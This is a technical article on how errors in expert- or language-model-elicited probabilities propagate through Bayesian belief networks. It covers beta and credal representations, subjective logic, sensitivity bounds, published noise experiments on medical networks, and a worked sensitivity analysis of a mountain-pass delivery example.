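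This form keeps the median at the stated value but moves the mean. With a standard deviation of 0.85, a distribution with a median of 0.7 has a mean of 0.68, which hardly matters. One with a median of 0.01 has a mean of 0.014, so an expected loss calculated from the mean is 40% higher than one calculated from the median. At a standard deviation of 2.3 or more in natural logarithms (1 in base-10), the curve has one peak near 0 and another near 1, which is a strange way to represent doubt about a value such as 0.8.

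Beta distributions can also misstate the error near 0 and 1. If a builder treats every expert answer as worth 20 cases, an input of 0.01 gets a standard deviation of 0.022, more than twice the input. Expressing an error of a factor of 1.5 at 0.01 requires beta parameters that sum to about 600.

Converting to odds keeps every range between 0 and 1, but the range may still be too narrow. For example, the clinicians' median estimate of the probability of breast cancer before a mammogram had odds 21 times too high. For rare events that an expert has seldom seen, a builder should use a much larger factor or find a recorded base rate.

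### Sets of probabilities

Imprecise probability is a branch of statistics that represents uncertainty with a set of probability distributions. A credal set is a set of distributions that is closed (it includes its boundary) and convex (it includes every mixture of its members). For a single yes-or-no event, a credal set is an interval of probabilities. When a variable has three or more values, a credal set can hold more information than a separate interval for each value.

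Suppose the pass can be closed, open in one lane or fully open, and the manager gives probability ranges of 0.6 to 0.8, 0.1 to 0.3, and 0 to 0.2. The delays are 10 hours, 2 hours and none, respectively. The credal set contains every combination within those ranges that adds up to 1. The shortest expected delay is 6.4 hours, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the longest is 8.4 hours, with 0.8, 0.2 and 0. Using all the lowest or all the highest probabilities would give 6.2 or 8.6 hours, which no combination in the credal set produces. *Reversible Imprecise Markov Chains* (2025) calls the shortest and longest expected delays the lower and upper expectations, and notes that linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can find the lower one efficiently.

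When the conclusion is a range, there may be no single best decision. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) uses several fine-tuned versions of one language model to produce a credal set, and the system commits to an answer only if no distribution in the set makes another answer more likely. If the probability of closure is between 0.6 and 0.8, the probability of staying open is at most 0.4, so the system would answer "closed". If the probability of closure is between 0.45 and 0.95, the probability of staying open could be as high as 0.55, so the system would return both answers.

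### Subjective logic

The certainty factors in the medical program MYCIN ran from −1 to 1. In the original scheme, each was a measure of belief minus a measure of disbelief. A value of 0 could mean either equally strong evidence for and against a diagnosis or no evidence at all, and a doctor could not tell which from the number.

Subjective logic keeps the two cases apart. An "opinion" in this system has four parts: belief b, disbelief d, uncertainty u and a base rate a, which is the probability someone would assign with no evidence. The first three add up to 1. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, give the formulas for r observations in favour and s against:

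b = r/(r + s + 2), d = s/(r + s + 2), u = 2/(r + s + 2).

The 2 is a conventional weight for the starting state, and a larger weight would make the uncertainty shrink more slowly. The expected probability is b + a × u.

Jøsang's *Belief Calculus* maps every opinion of this kind to a beta distribution with α = r + 2a and β = s + 2(1 − a), where r and s are the numbers of observations for and against, and a is the base rate. With a base rate of 0.5, Beta(14, 6) corresponds to 13 observations for and 5 against, which gives a belief of 0.65, a disbelief of 0.25 and an uncertainty of 0.10. For Beta(3, 1.3), belief is about 0.47, disbelief 0.07 and uncertainty 0.47. Both opinions have an expected probability of about 0.7, but the second depends much more on the base rate. If the base rate changes from 0.5 to 0.2, the first opinion's expected probability falls to 0.67 and the second's to 0.56.

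Some inputs have no matching opinion. *An Empirical Evaluation of the Approximation of Subjective Logic Operators* (2018) gives the formulas for converting a beta distribution back into an opinion and requires both α and β to exceed 1. An input of 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.2 has a β of about 0.1, so the formula would produce a negative value for disbelief.

The main attraction of subjective logic is its rules for combining opinions. Herd and Heinemann used them in a safety argument for a program that detects traffic cones near roadworks. In tests, the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956 and an uncertainty of only 0.0008. These counts measured only sampling error, not whether the test resembled real roads. Herd and Heinemann then raised the uncertainty by hand because they doubted that the test data were good enough.

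They also deliberately departed from Bayesian updating. Under Bayesian updating, a few failures after more than 2,000 successes hardly change the estimate. Their rule turns belief directly into disbelief when the detector breaks a safety limit, so confidence drops at once. This makes sense for an alarm, but the resulting numbers are no longer the probabilities that the evidence supports.

### When the spread changes the answer

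A second-order distribution is a distribution over the possible values of a probability, and for many purposes only its mean matters. Pearl (2013), in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, points out that someone betting on a single event can do no better than to use the mean. The manager should therefore accept the same odds on tonight's closure under Beta(14, 6) as under Beta(3, 1.3), since both have a mean of about 0.7. The mean is also enough to calculate the average of any straight-line function of the input. In the mountain-pass network, the chance of closure is 0.3x + 0.07, where x is the chance of closure in heavy snow, so it averages 0.28 whenever x averages 0.7, however widely x is spread.

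The mean is also enough when a program reasons from effect to cause about one case, if the errors in the table entries are independent. Suppose the chance of closure without heavy snow is equally likely to be 0 or 0.2. If the pass has closed, the chance of heavy snow is 1 in the first case and 0.60 in the second. A simple average of these, 0.80, is wrong because closure is more likely in the second case (a chance of 0.35, compared with 0.21), so the closure is evidence for that case. Weighting the two results by those chances gives 0.75, the same answer the program calculates from the mean entry of 0.1.

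The spread matters when a system uses the same uncertain number many times. The chance that the pass closes on all of the next ten snowy nights is 0.7 to the tenth power, or 2.8%, if 0.7 is exact. With Beta(14, 6) it is 5.7%, and with Beta(3, 1.3) it is 16%, because the true rate may be much higher than 0.7 and the same rate applies every night.

The spread also determines how far new data should move a system's estimate. Expert probabilities can serve as a starting belief to update with new data, as *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends for AI risk. If the pass closes on 4 of the next 10 snowy nights, the program adds 4 to α and 6 to β. The estimate falls from about 0.7 to 0.60 if the program started with Beta(14, 6), and to 0.49 if it started with Beta(3, 1.3). A single probability of 0.7 doesn't specify how far the estimate should move.

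Errors that several inputs share can matter even if the system uses each input only once. Suppose a conclusion requires ten events. One expert gives each of them a probability of 0.9 and another gives each 0.5, so every input averages 0.7. If the program runs once with each expert's numbers and averages the results, the chance of all ten events is 17%. If it picks an expert at random for each input separately, the chance is 2.8%, because each expert's errors no longer occur together.

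Finally, the spread helps a builder decide whether to collect more data. Suppose the manager reroutes deliveries whenever the chance of closure exceeds 0.6. Under Beta(14, 6), there is a 16% chance that the right value is below 0.6 and she is rerouting unnecessarily. Under Beta(3, 1.3) the chance is 29%, so checking old records is more useful. Pearl quotes a medical example from Spiegelhalter. A specialist may put a patient's chance of stomach cancer at 10% both before asking any questions and after asking them all. An invasive examination may be reasonable only in the second case, because by then more questions are unlikely to change the estimate.

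### One number or a set

Pearl argues that ordinary probability can express doubt about a probability. His example is a coin from a dishonest gambler's basement. The coin has an 80% chance of being fair, a 10% chance of landing heads 60% of the time, and a 10% chance of landing heads 40% of the time. The probability of heads is 0.5, the same as for a coin from someone's pocket, but it could change if we learned how the gambler had made the coin. For Pearl, being unsure of a probability means knowing of plausible facts that would change it.

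The manager's uncertainty can work the same way. Suppose her second plough works 80% of the time, and the chance of closure is 0.65 when it works and 0.9 when it does not. The overall chance is 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the same as in Beta(14, 6), but it comes from one ordinary variable that the builder can add to the network. Pearl counts only causes of an event as sources of doubt about its probability. If a bell rings whenever a coin lands heads, listening for it would change our belief in heads from 0.5 to 0 or 1, but learning that the bell exists does not make anyone less sure that the coin is fair.

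*Higher Order Probabilities* (2013) argues that a probability distribution over probability distributions has no conceptual advantage over a single joint distribution over both levels, because the two are mathematically equivalent. However, merging the levels can lose information.

Supporters of credal sets reply that this assumes someone can supply the distribution. If an expert says "somewhere between 0.6 and 0.8" and a builder enters Beta(14, 6), the builder has added a claim the expert didn't make, that 0.7 is more plausible than 0.61. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes credal sets as a way to represent uncertainty that no single precise distribution can capture, and credits the philosopher Isaac Levi and the statistician Peter Walley with the foundations. An agent that uses a set can choose the action with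 the best worst-case outcome, which is sensible if an opponent may exploit its mistakes or an error would be disastrous.

Sets can demand too much computation, which is partly why *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) chose ordinary belief networks over credal networks, which are belief networks with sets as inputs. Choosing the edges of a set also takes judgment. An expert who cannot say whether 0.7 is more plausible than 0.61 may find it just as hard to say why 0.60 is possible and 0.59 is not.

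Given the measured errors, a distribution suits most expert inputs. Repeated answers from the same doctor cluster, so values near the corrected estimate are more plausible than values far away. A set is better when two experts disagree for reasons nobody can weigh, such as rival theories of how a disease spreads. In that case, running the network once for each theory and reporting both results is more honest than reporting the average.

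### Error in recent systems

Several systems from 2025 and 2026 estimate risks from AI using probabilities from experts or language models, and they treat the error in those probabilities very differently. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* treats it in the most detail. It applies the method of Murray and colleagues to nine kinds of cyberattack. Nine security experts gave estimates for one kind, and a language model, prompted to answer as five different experts, gave estimates on a larger scale. For every input, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a confidence that the truth lay between them. The program fits a beta distribution to these figures. For example, an expert who gives a best guess of 0.7, a range of 0.5 to 0.85 and a confidence of 80% gets roughly Beta(8, 4), which has a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation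 of 0.13.

The program then runs the network thousands of times with values drawn from these distributions. In each run it takes all the inputs from one expert, which preserves the correlation between that expert's errors on different inputs. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) instead recommends merging the experts' opinions on each uncertain quantity into one distribution before running the network. That is simpler, but it loses the correlation if the program then draws each input separately.

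The weakness of the first method is that experts set the width of their own distributions, and people usually make their ranges too narrow. The width of each of the nine experts' ranges was only a rough guide to how far the expert's best guess was from the group's average. The rank correlation between the two averaged 0.38 and ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts.

The width of a range can also change the estimate itself. In some of the nine models, giving attackers access to AI appeared to reduce the expected damage, partly because the language model gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges for attacks with AI than the lopsided ones for attacks without it, which lowered the mean. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, records doubts about replacing experts with language models because the approach is new and lacks empirical validation. Participants still wanted to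 test it, since qualified experts are scarce and expensive.

Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026), in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, estimate how strongly the evidence suggests that various AI systems and animals are conscious. They described the links between variables with phrases such as "strong support", assigned each phrase a ratio such as 8 to 1, and turned the results into beta distributions. They set α + β to 10 in every distribution to leave moderate room for learning. As a result, a link of 0.7 has a standard deviation of 0.14, while a link of 0.02, which their strongest category produces, has a standard deviation of 0.04, twice the link's value.

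The model uses experts' numbers for the observable traits differently. If experts on average give a 0.7 chance that a system has a certain trait, the trait is present in 70% of the runs. This method represents uncertainty about the trait, but it treats the 0.7 as exact and ignores disagreement between experts. The model also draws each trait independently, although Shiller and colleagues acknowledge that related traits should often appear together.

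Other systems record no error. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) have language models play a group of experts, who give each part of a safety argument a single probability. They found that a small argument with seven parts needs 99.3% confidence in every part to reach 95% overall. If the odds for each part were too high by a factor of 1.5, overall confidence should be 93%, but a single probability per part doesn't show the reader this possible error.

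Dai and colleagues tried to learn the width from data by training a small language model to turn another model's forecast into a mixture of beta distributions over the event's probability. The model could not learn the width from outcomes alone, because each forecasting question has only one outcome, and distributions with the same mean, such as Beta(30, 20) and Beta(3, 2), give a single event the same chance. Dai and colleagues therefore also trained the model on the spread of human forecasts for each question, or on the movement of market prices where individual forecasts were missing.

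The forecasts with wider distributions were less accurate. Part of this relationship is mathematical, because both the variance of a beta distribution and the expected Brier score are largest for probabilities near 0.5. The human data measure disagreement, not error, so if everyone in the crowd has the same wrong belief, the model learns a narrow distribution around the wrong value.

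## How input error changes a system's conclusions

Suppose a delivery arrives on time only if five independent things all go right, and an expert gives each a probability of 0.8. The chance of all five going right is 0.8 to the fifth power, or 0.33. How far off is the 0.33 if each 0.8 is typically off by 0.1?

If the five errors are independent, they partly cancel. A standard deviation of 0.1 is 12.5% of 0.8, and five errors of that size combine to 12.5% × √5, or about 28%. The conclusion of 0.33 therefore has a standard deviation of about 0.09.

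If one expert gave all five numbers, the errors may all be in the same direction. The chance that all five go right is 0.17 if every correct value is 0.7, and 0.59 if every correct value is 0.9. Overconfidence makes the first case more likely, because it makes all five of the expert's 0.8s too high. The program's answer is then about twice what it should be.

The difference between the effects of independent and shared errors grows with the length of the chain. With 20 premises at 0.8, independent errors of 0.1 change the product by about 60%, while a shared error of 0.1 can reduce it by 93%.

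Input error can affect the chance of success less when a plan has alternatives than when it depends on a chain of steps. If the delivery needs only one of five independent routes to be open, and each is open with probability 0.8, the chance of getting through is 0.9997. Lowering every 0.8 to 0.7 reduces that chance only to 0.998, but it makes failure almost eight times as likely, which matters if a failure would do serious harm.

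### One wrong input

Chan and Darwiche (2011), in *When do Numbers Really Matter?*, proved a limit on how much a single input can change a conclusion in any belief network. If an input with two possible values changes, the log-odds of any conclusion change by no more than the log-odds of the input. So if the input's odds are off by a factor of 1.5, the conclusion's odds are off by at most a factor of 1.5.

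Chan and Darwiche use the example of a small network about the evacuation of a building. A fire or tampering can set off the alarm, people then leave, and someone may report that they are leaving. Given such a report and no smoke, the network gave a probability of 0.50 for tampering. Chan and Darwiche thought it should be at least 0.65, and used their program, SamIam, to find which single input would have to change. One solution was to raise the prior probability of tampering, its probability before any evidence, from 0.02 to 0.036. This increase of 0.016 raises the conclusion by 0.15, about nine times as much. In log-odds, both rise by about 0.6, because the evidence multiplies the prior odds by a fixed factor.

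The theorem follows from the way a belief network calculates probabilities. The program adds up products of table entries, and each product contains the input x, or 1 − x, or neither. The probability of the evidence together with the conclusion is therefore some amount times x plus some amount times 1 − x. (A constant can go into both amounts, because x and 1 − x add up to 1.) The same is true of the evidence together with the opposite conclusion. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the odds of the conclusion, and dividing top and bottom by 1 − x leaves

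odds of conclusion = (A × o + B) / (C × o + D),

where o is the odds of the input, and A, B, C and D are numbers that do not depend on it and are never negative. Now multiply o by 1.5. The top grows by a factor between 1 and 1.5, and so does the bottom, so the ratio cannot rise or fall by more than a factor of 1.5.

Chan and Darwiche used calculus instead. They showed that a conclusion q changes at most q(1 − q)/(x(1 − x)) times as fast as the input x, and then integrated this bound. At the start of the tampering example, the bound is 0.25/0.0196, or about 13. It is high when the input is near 0 or 1 and the conclusion is near 0.5.

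The theorem gives the range in which a single input can vary without moving a conclusion by more than 0.05:

| Input | Range that keeps a conclusion of 0.9 between 0.85 and 0.95 | Range that keeps a conclusion of 0.6 between 0.55 and 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.39 to 0.61 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| 0.2 | 0.14 to 0.28 | 0.17 to 0.23 |
| 0.05 | 0.032 to 0.077 | 0.041 to 0.061 |
| 0.01 | 0.006 to 0.016 | 0.008 to 0.012 |

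An error of 0.1 in an input of 0.5 is therefore safe for the conclusion of 0.9 but not for the conclusion of 0.6. These ranges are guaranteed for any network, but a particular network may tolerate much larger errors.

The theorem does not limit the error when an expert rounds a small probability to 0, because the log-odds then change by an infinite amount. Suppose two independent events have probabilities of 0.001 and 0.999, and the evidence shows that either both happened or neither did. These two cases are equally likely, so the second event now has a probability of 0.5. If the expert had rounded 0.001 to 0, the second event's probability would be 0 instead.

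For predictions, which run from causes to effects, another limit is often tighter. *The diameter of a stochastic matrix* (2024) studies robustness with variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. In the mountain-pass network, the pass closes with probability 0.7 in heavy snow and 0.1 without it, a difference of 0.6, so an error in the chance of snow causes an error 0.6 times as large in the chance of closure. The delivery is late with probability 0.9 if the pass closes and 0.2 if it doesn't, so the error in the chance of closure causes an error 0.7 times as large in the chance of a late delivery. Raising the chance of snow from 0.3 to 0.4 therefore raises the chance of a late delivery by only 0.042.

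### Several wrong inputs

If several inputs are wrong, we can correct them one at a time and apply the theorem at each step, so the conclusion's log-odds can move by at most the sum of the changes in the inputs' log-odds. As inputs are added, this limit soon becomes too loose to be useful. In the five-premise chain, raising each input from 0.8 to 0.9 changes its log-odds by 0.81, for a total of 4.05. That would allow the conclusion to rise from 0.33 to 0.97, but it actually rises to 0.59.

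Sometimes the log-odds of a conclusion change by nearly the full sum of the log-odds changes in the inputs. *Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Networks* (Chan and Darwiche, 2012) gives an example from the evacuation network, where fire has a probability of 5.2% when people are leaving but there is no smoke. Lowering the prior for fire from 1% to 0.47% would reduce this to 2.5%, as would raising the prior for tampering from 2% to 4.39%. Two smaller changes made together, to 0.61% for fire and 2.56% for tampering, would have the same effect. The sizes of these two log-odds changes add up to about 0.75, almost exactly the size of the change in the conclusion.

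Checking inputs one at a time can miss such combinations. For a different set of evidence, the network gave tampering a probability of 2.87%, and Chan and Darwiche looked for changes that would lower it to 1%. No change to a single entry in the alarm's table could do this, so the table looked irrelevant, but changing several entries together could.

For changes within one table, Chan and Darwiche use a more optimistic rule, in which the largest log-odds change in any row limits the change in the conclusion. This rule can fail. When the pass has closed, the odds of heavy snow are 3 to 1. Suppose the odds of the 0.7 chance of closure in heavy snow are multiplied by 1.5, and the odds of the 0.1 chance of closure otherwise are divided by 1.5. The odds of heavy snow then rise to 4.8 to 1, a factor of 1.6, which exceeds the rule's limit of 1.5. A builder should instead add the log-odds changes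 from all the rows, which here gives a limit of 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25.

The worst-case error is also a poor guide to the typical error. Suppose ten inputs are each off by a factor of about 1.5 in odds, and the conclusion is a probability of 0.5. If every error shifts the conclusion in the same direction by its full amount, the conclusion moves to 0.98. If the errors are independent, the shift in log-odds has a standard deviation of at most about 0.41 × √10, or 1.28, so one standard deviation either way gives a range of at most about 0.22 to 0.78.

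### Noise in three medical networks

How large the typical effect is in real networks is a question for experiments. In the mid-1990s, Henrion and colleagues took three networks of 42, 146 and 245 nodes from a larger medical model of liver and bile diseases. They used the full model to generate artificial patients, so they knew which diseases each patient had. Then they added random noise to the log-odds of the inputs, separately for three types:

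- links, the chance that a disease causes a finding
- leaks, the chance that a finding appears without any of the listed causes
- priors, the chance of each disease before any findings

With every finding available and no noise, a network gave an average probability of 0.978 to the truth, meaning the presence of a disease the patient had or the absence of one the patient didn't have.

The experiment took 291,200 runs on 273 versions of the networks. Noise in the links did the most damage, but the losses were modest even at a standard deviation of 2 in base-10 log-odds. Noise that large moves half of all inputs of 0.5 above 0.957 or below 0.043. Noise in the leaks and priors caused a sharp decline only at a standard deviation of 3.

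Noise in links made the networks miss more diseases, because on average it makes a finding count less in favour of a disease and the absence of that finding count more against the disease. Noise in leaks made the networks raise more false alarms, because it makes findings look like stronger evidence than they are.

One reason Henrion and colleagues gave for the robustness is that many of the correct conclusions were already close to 0 or 1, where noise has little effect on them. Chan and Darwiche's limit on the slope supports this, since it shrinks to zero as the conclusion approaches 0 or 1.

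The other reason is that symmetric noise cancels out in an average. Suppose the right probability of a disease is 0.7. System A always gives 0.7, while system B gives 1 half the time and 0.4 the other half. Both give the correct diagnosis an average probability of 0.58, because B's answers also average 0.7.

This is a weakness of the measure, though, not a reason to trust system B. By the Brier score, A gets 0.21 and B gets 0.30, which is worse than answering 50% every time. Measuring the average probability given to the truth rewards exaggeration. A system that always gave 1 in these cases would average 0.70 and beat the accurate system A. Henrion and colleagues acknowledged that their score could reward noisy networks for disagreeing with accurate ones. They also warned that networks used for prediction might be more sensitive to error, and that they had not tested the systematic biases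 psychologists have found in people.

*Making Sensitivity Analysis Computationally Efficient* (2013) took the view that such experiments allow no firm conclusion about how sensitive belief networks are.

### Noise and the right diagnosis

In *Sensitivity of Bayesian Networks to Noise in Their Parameters*, Oniśko and Druzdzel repeated the earlier experiment on Hepar II, a network of 70 variables for diagnosing liver diseases. The average probability of the true diagnosis rose as they added noise, probably because noise tends to raise the small priors of rare diseases. But the noise also changed which disease came out as most likely for individual patients, so diagnoses can change even when the average looks stable.

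They then counted correct diagnoses instead, using eight models (Hepar II and seven smaller ones that they built from public medical data sets). For each patient, the program learned the model's probabilities from all the other patients, added noise to those probabilities, and diagnosed the patient it had left out. Every model became less accurate as the noise grew. Accuracy fell least with overconfident noise, more with symmetric noise, and most with underconfident noise.

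Oniśko and Druzdzel concluded that noise with a standard deviation below about 0.2 in base-10 log-odds has little effect on accuracy. Their main experiment raised the noise in steps of 0.5, so the 0.2 figure is an interpolation between 0 and 0.5. The rule of thumb puts most inputs above 0.2, since an error of 0.1 to 0.2 in a probability of 0.5 is 0.18 to 0.37 in these units. An error that turns 0.8 into 0.7 is 0.23, and one that turns 0.9 into 0.8 is 0.35. The experiment therefore supports a small loss of accuracy at the bottom of the 0.18 to 0.37 range. The rest of the range lies between the two tested levels, and some models were already noticeably less accurate at 0.5.

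In Hepar II, noise in the laboratory tests did the most damage, followed by noise in the diseases' own probabilities, while noise in the patient's history and the physical examination did less. In most of the models where the comparison was possible, noise in the variables closest to the disease mattered most.

### Is the right diagnosis too easy a test?

A system can pick the right disease even when its probabilities are badly wrong, because the choice depends only on which disease ranks first. Suppose a disease has a prior probability of 0.5 and a patient has five independent findings, each twice as likely with the disease as without it. The odds are 32 to 1 that the patient has the disease, so the chance that the patient is healthy is 3%. An overconfident expert might say that each finding is four times as likely with the disease. The calculated odds are then 1,024 to 1, and the chance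 that the patient is healthy appears to be 0.1%. The diagnosis is the same, so an evaluation that only counts correct diagnoses would miss the error. But a doctor who skips a confirming biopsy whenever the chance of being wrong is below 1% would wrongly skip it for this patient.

The number of correct diagnoses is also insensitive to input error only when one diagnosis is clearly more probable than the others. *Analysing Sensitivity Data from Probabilistic Networks* (Van der Gaag and Renooij, 2013) examines a version of the oesophageal cancer network with 932 probabilities, using real data from 156 patients. The network's main output is the stage of the cancer, which affects the choice of treatment. For one patient, lowering a single input from 0.05 to 0.048 changed the most likely stage. That input was the probability that a scan shows the tumour has grown into neighbouring tissue when it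 hasn't. For other patients, some inputs could take any value from 0 to 1 without changing the most likely stage. Van der Gaag and Renooij concluded that sensitivity varies from one application to another.

### Overconfident noise and overconfident people

The finding that overconfident noise is nearly harmless depends on how Oniśko and Druzdzel generated the noise. It would otherwise be good news for system builders, since experts are often overconfident.

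To simulate overconfidence, their program lowered the smallest probability in each row of a table by a random amount of log-odds and added the difference to the largest. A shift of 0.5 turns a row of 0.6 and 0.4 into 0.83 and 0.17, so the likelier outcome stays the likelier one. To simulate underconfidence, the program lowered the largest probability and added the difference to the smallest. The same shift turns 0.6 and 0.4 into 0.32 and 0.68, which makes the other outcome likelier. When the shifts have a standard deviation of 0.5, this reversal happens in nearly three quarters of rows that start at 0.6 and 0.4. A truly underconfident expert would say something like 0.55 and stay on the same side of 0.5. The reversals probably cause much of the harm from the underconfident noise.

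Overconfident people are often on the wrong side of 0.5, whereas the kind of overconfident noise used in the experiment never moves an estimate to the wrong side. When Friedman's security officials called statements 90% likely, 43% of those statements were false. The clinicians who overestimated the chance of pneumonia were also on the wrong side of 0.5. The same can happen to the unbiased judge whose noise made her look overconfident. If her noise and the true log-odds both have a standard deviation of 1, the right probability is below 0.5 about 27% of the time when she says 0.7.

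The experiment therefore shows that exaggeration does little harm to the ranking of diagnoses when the expert has the direction right. When the expert is sometimes wrong about the direction, the results for symmetric noise are a better guide, and exaggeration makes those errors more harmful.

### Real errors from language models

All these experiments used artificial errors. *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (Nafar, Venable and colleagues, 2025) tested real ones by giving language models the graphs of eighty published networks and asking for every probability in their tables. Most of the models' tables were closer to the published ones than tables that gave every outcome the same probability.

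They then used nine data sets to test whether GPT-4o's estimates were good enough for classification. For each data set, they learned a graph from the data and filled in its tables twice, once with GPT-4o's estimates and once with frequencies from the data. Because the graph stayed the same, any difference in the results comes from the numbers in the tables. They scored the results with macro F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and runs from 0 to 1.

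| Source of the probabilities | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random guessing, no network | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o alone | 0.57 |
| 10 records alone | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o and 10 records | 0.70 |
| All the training records | 0.71 |

The averages combine very different results. On a data set on coronary artery disease, GPT-4o's numbers scored 0.87 and the full data scored 0.83. On 1984 votes in the US House of Representatives, GPT-4o's numbers scored 0.24, far below random guessing, while the full data scored 0.94. A score that low suggests that many of the inputs favored the wrong outcome, which is the type of error the overconfident noise did not include. The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

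The table also suggests a remedy that needs little data. Nafar and colleagues treated each estimate as a few imaginary records and added real records to them. Adding ten real records recovered almost all of the lost accuracy. A builder can update an expert's beta distribution in the same way.

### How to run a sensitivity analysis

A sensitivity analysis shows which errors matter in a particular network. It starts from a conclusion and a decision that depends on it. Suppose a haulage company waives its late fee if the probability of heavy snow, given that the delivery was late, is above 0.5. In the mountain-pass network that probability is 0.52, so the company waives the fee.

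The builder next corrects any known bias in the inputs and gives each one a plausible range, preferably in odds. Any 0 or 1 that isn't certain by definition also needs a small correction. *ANCHOR* (2026), a system that gets conditional probabilities from a language model, smooths all of them before running a belief network on them.

The program then varies each input over its range while holding the others fixed. In the table, the range is a factor of 1.5 in odds, which is an error of 0.1 at a probability of 0.5. The last column gives the input value at which heavy snow stops being the more likely explanation. Van der Gaag and Renooij call the distance from the original estimate to that value the admissible deviation.

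| Input | Value | Range | Chance of heavy snow if the delivery is late | Decision changes at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy snow | 0.3 | 0.22 to 0.39 | 0.42 to 0.62 | 0.28 |
| Closure with heavy snow | 0.7 | 0.61 to 0.78 | 0.50 to 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Closure without heavy snow | 0.1 | 0.07 to 0.14 | 0.54 to 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Late if the pass closes | 0.9 | 0.86 to 0.93 | 0.52 to 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Late if it stays open | 0.2 | 0.14 to 0.27 | 0.57 to 0.48 | 0.23 |

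The decision is most sensitive to the chance of heavy snow, and an error of only 0.02 in that estimate changes it. The chance of a late delivery if the pass closes has almost no effect.

Software can compute how a conclusion changes with each input, even in large networks. Each conclusion is a ratio of two linear functions of the input, so a program needs only a few calculations per input to find the whole curve. *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2024) uses the R package bnmonitor to draw these curves, and mentions YODO, a method that computes their slopes exactly. A slope alone can mislead, because the curve may bend sharply nearby. In one curve from the oesophageal cancer network, the slope was 0.53 at the expert's value of 0.07 but 4.74 at 0.02.

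The builder should repeat the analysis with the kind of evidence the system will receive in use, because the evidence changes which inputs are important. With no patient data, 206 of the 932 inputs in the oesophageal network affected its conclusion about the stage. With a patient's findings entered, the number rose as high as 826.

After that, all the inputs have to vary together. In *Towards Uncertainty Analysis of Bayesian Networks*, Van der Gaag, Kuijper and colleagues explain that analysing more than two inputs at a time takes too long and gives results that are hard to read, so the practical method is to draw random values for all the inputs and run the network many times. Their example uses normal errors of 0.1 on every input, and they warn that discarding draws below 0 raises the average of small inputs. For the late delivery, independent errors of a factor of 1.5 put the chance of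 heavy snow between about 0.41 and 0.64 in two thirds of the runs. If all five errors push the same way, the range is 0.34 to 0.71. The theorem alone guarantees only a range of 0.13 to 0.89.

Drawing each input separately treats the errors as independent, so the builder should also make runs in which all of one expert's inputs are too high, or all are too extreme. To find the outer limits of the conclusions, the builder can put a range on every input, and pyAgrum's *Sensitivity analysis for Bayesian networks using credal networks* shows how to convert an ordinary network this way.

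The builder can use the results to decide where to spend effort. In the example, uncertainty about the chance of heavy snow causes about three quarters of the variance in the conclusion's log-odds, and the builder can get that chance from weather records. Interviewing the expert again about how often closures delay deliveries would waste their time. If the decision still changes within the remaining range, the company should treat the case as undecided and check that night's weather report.
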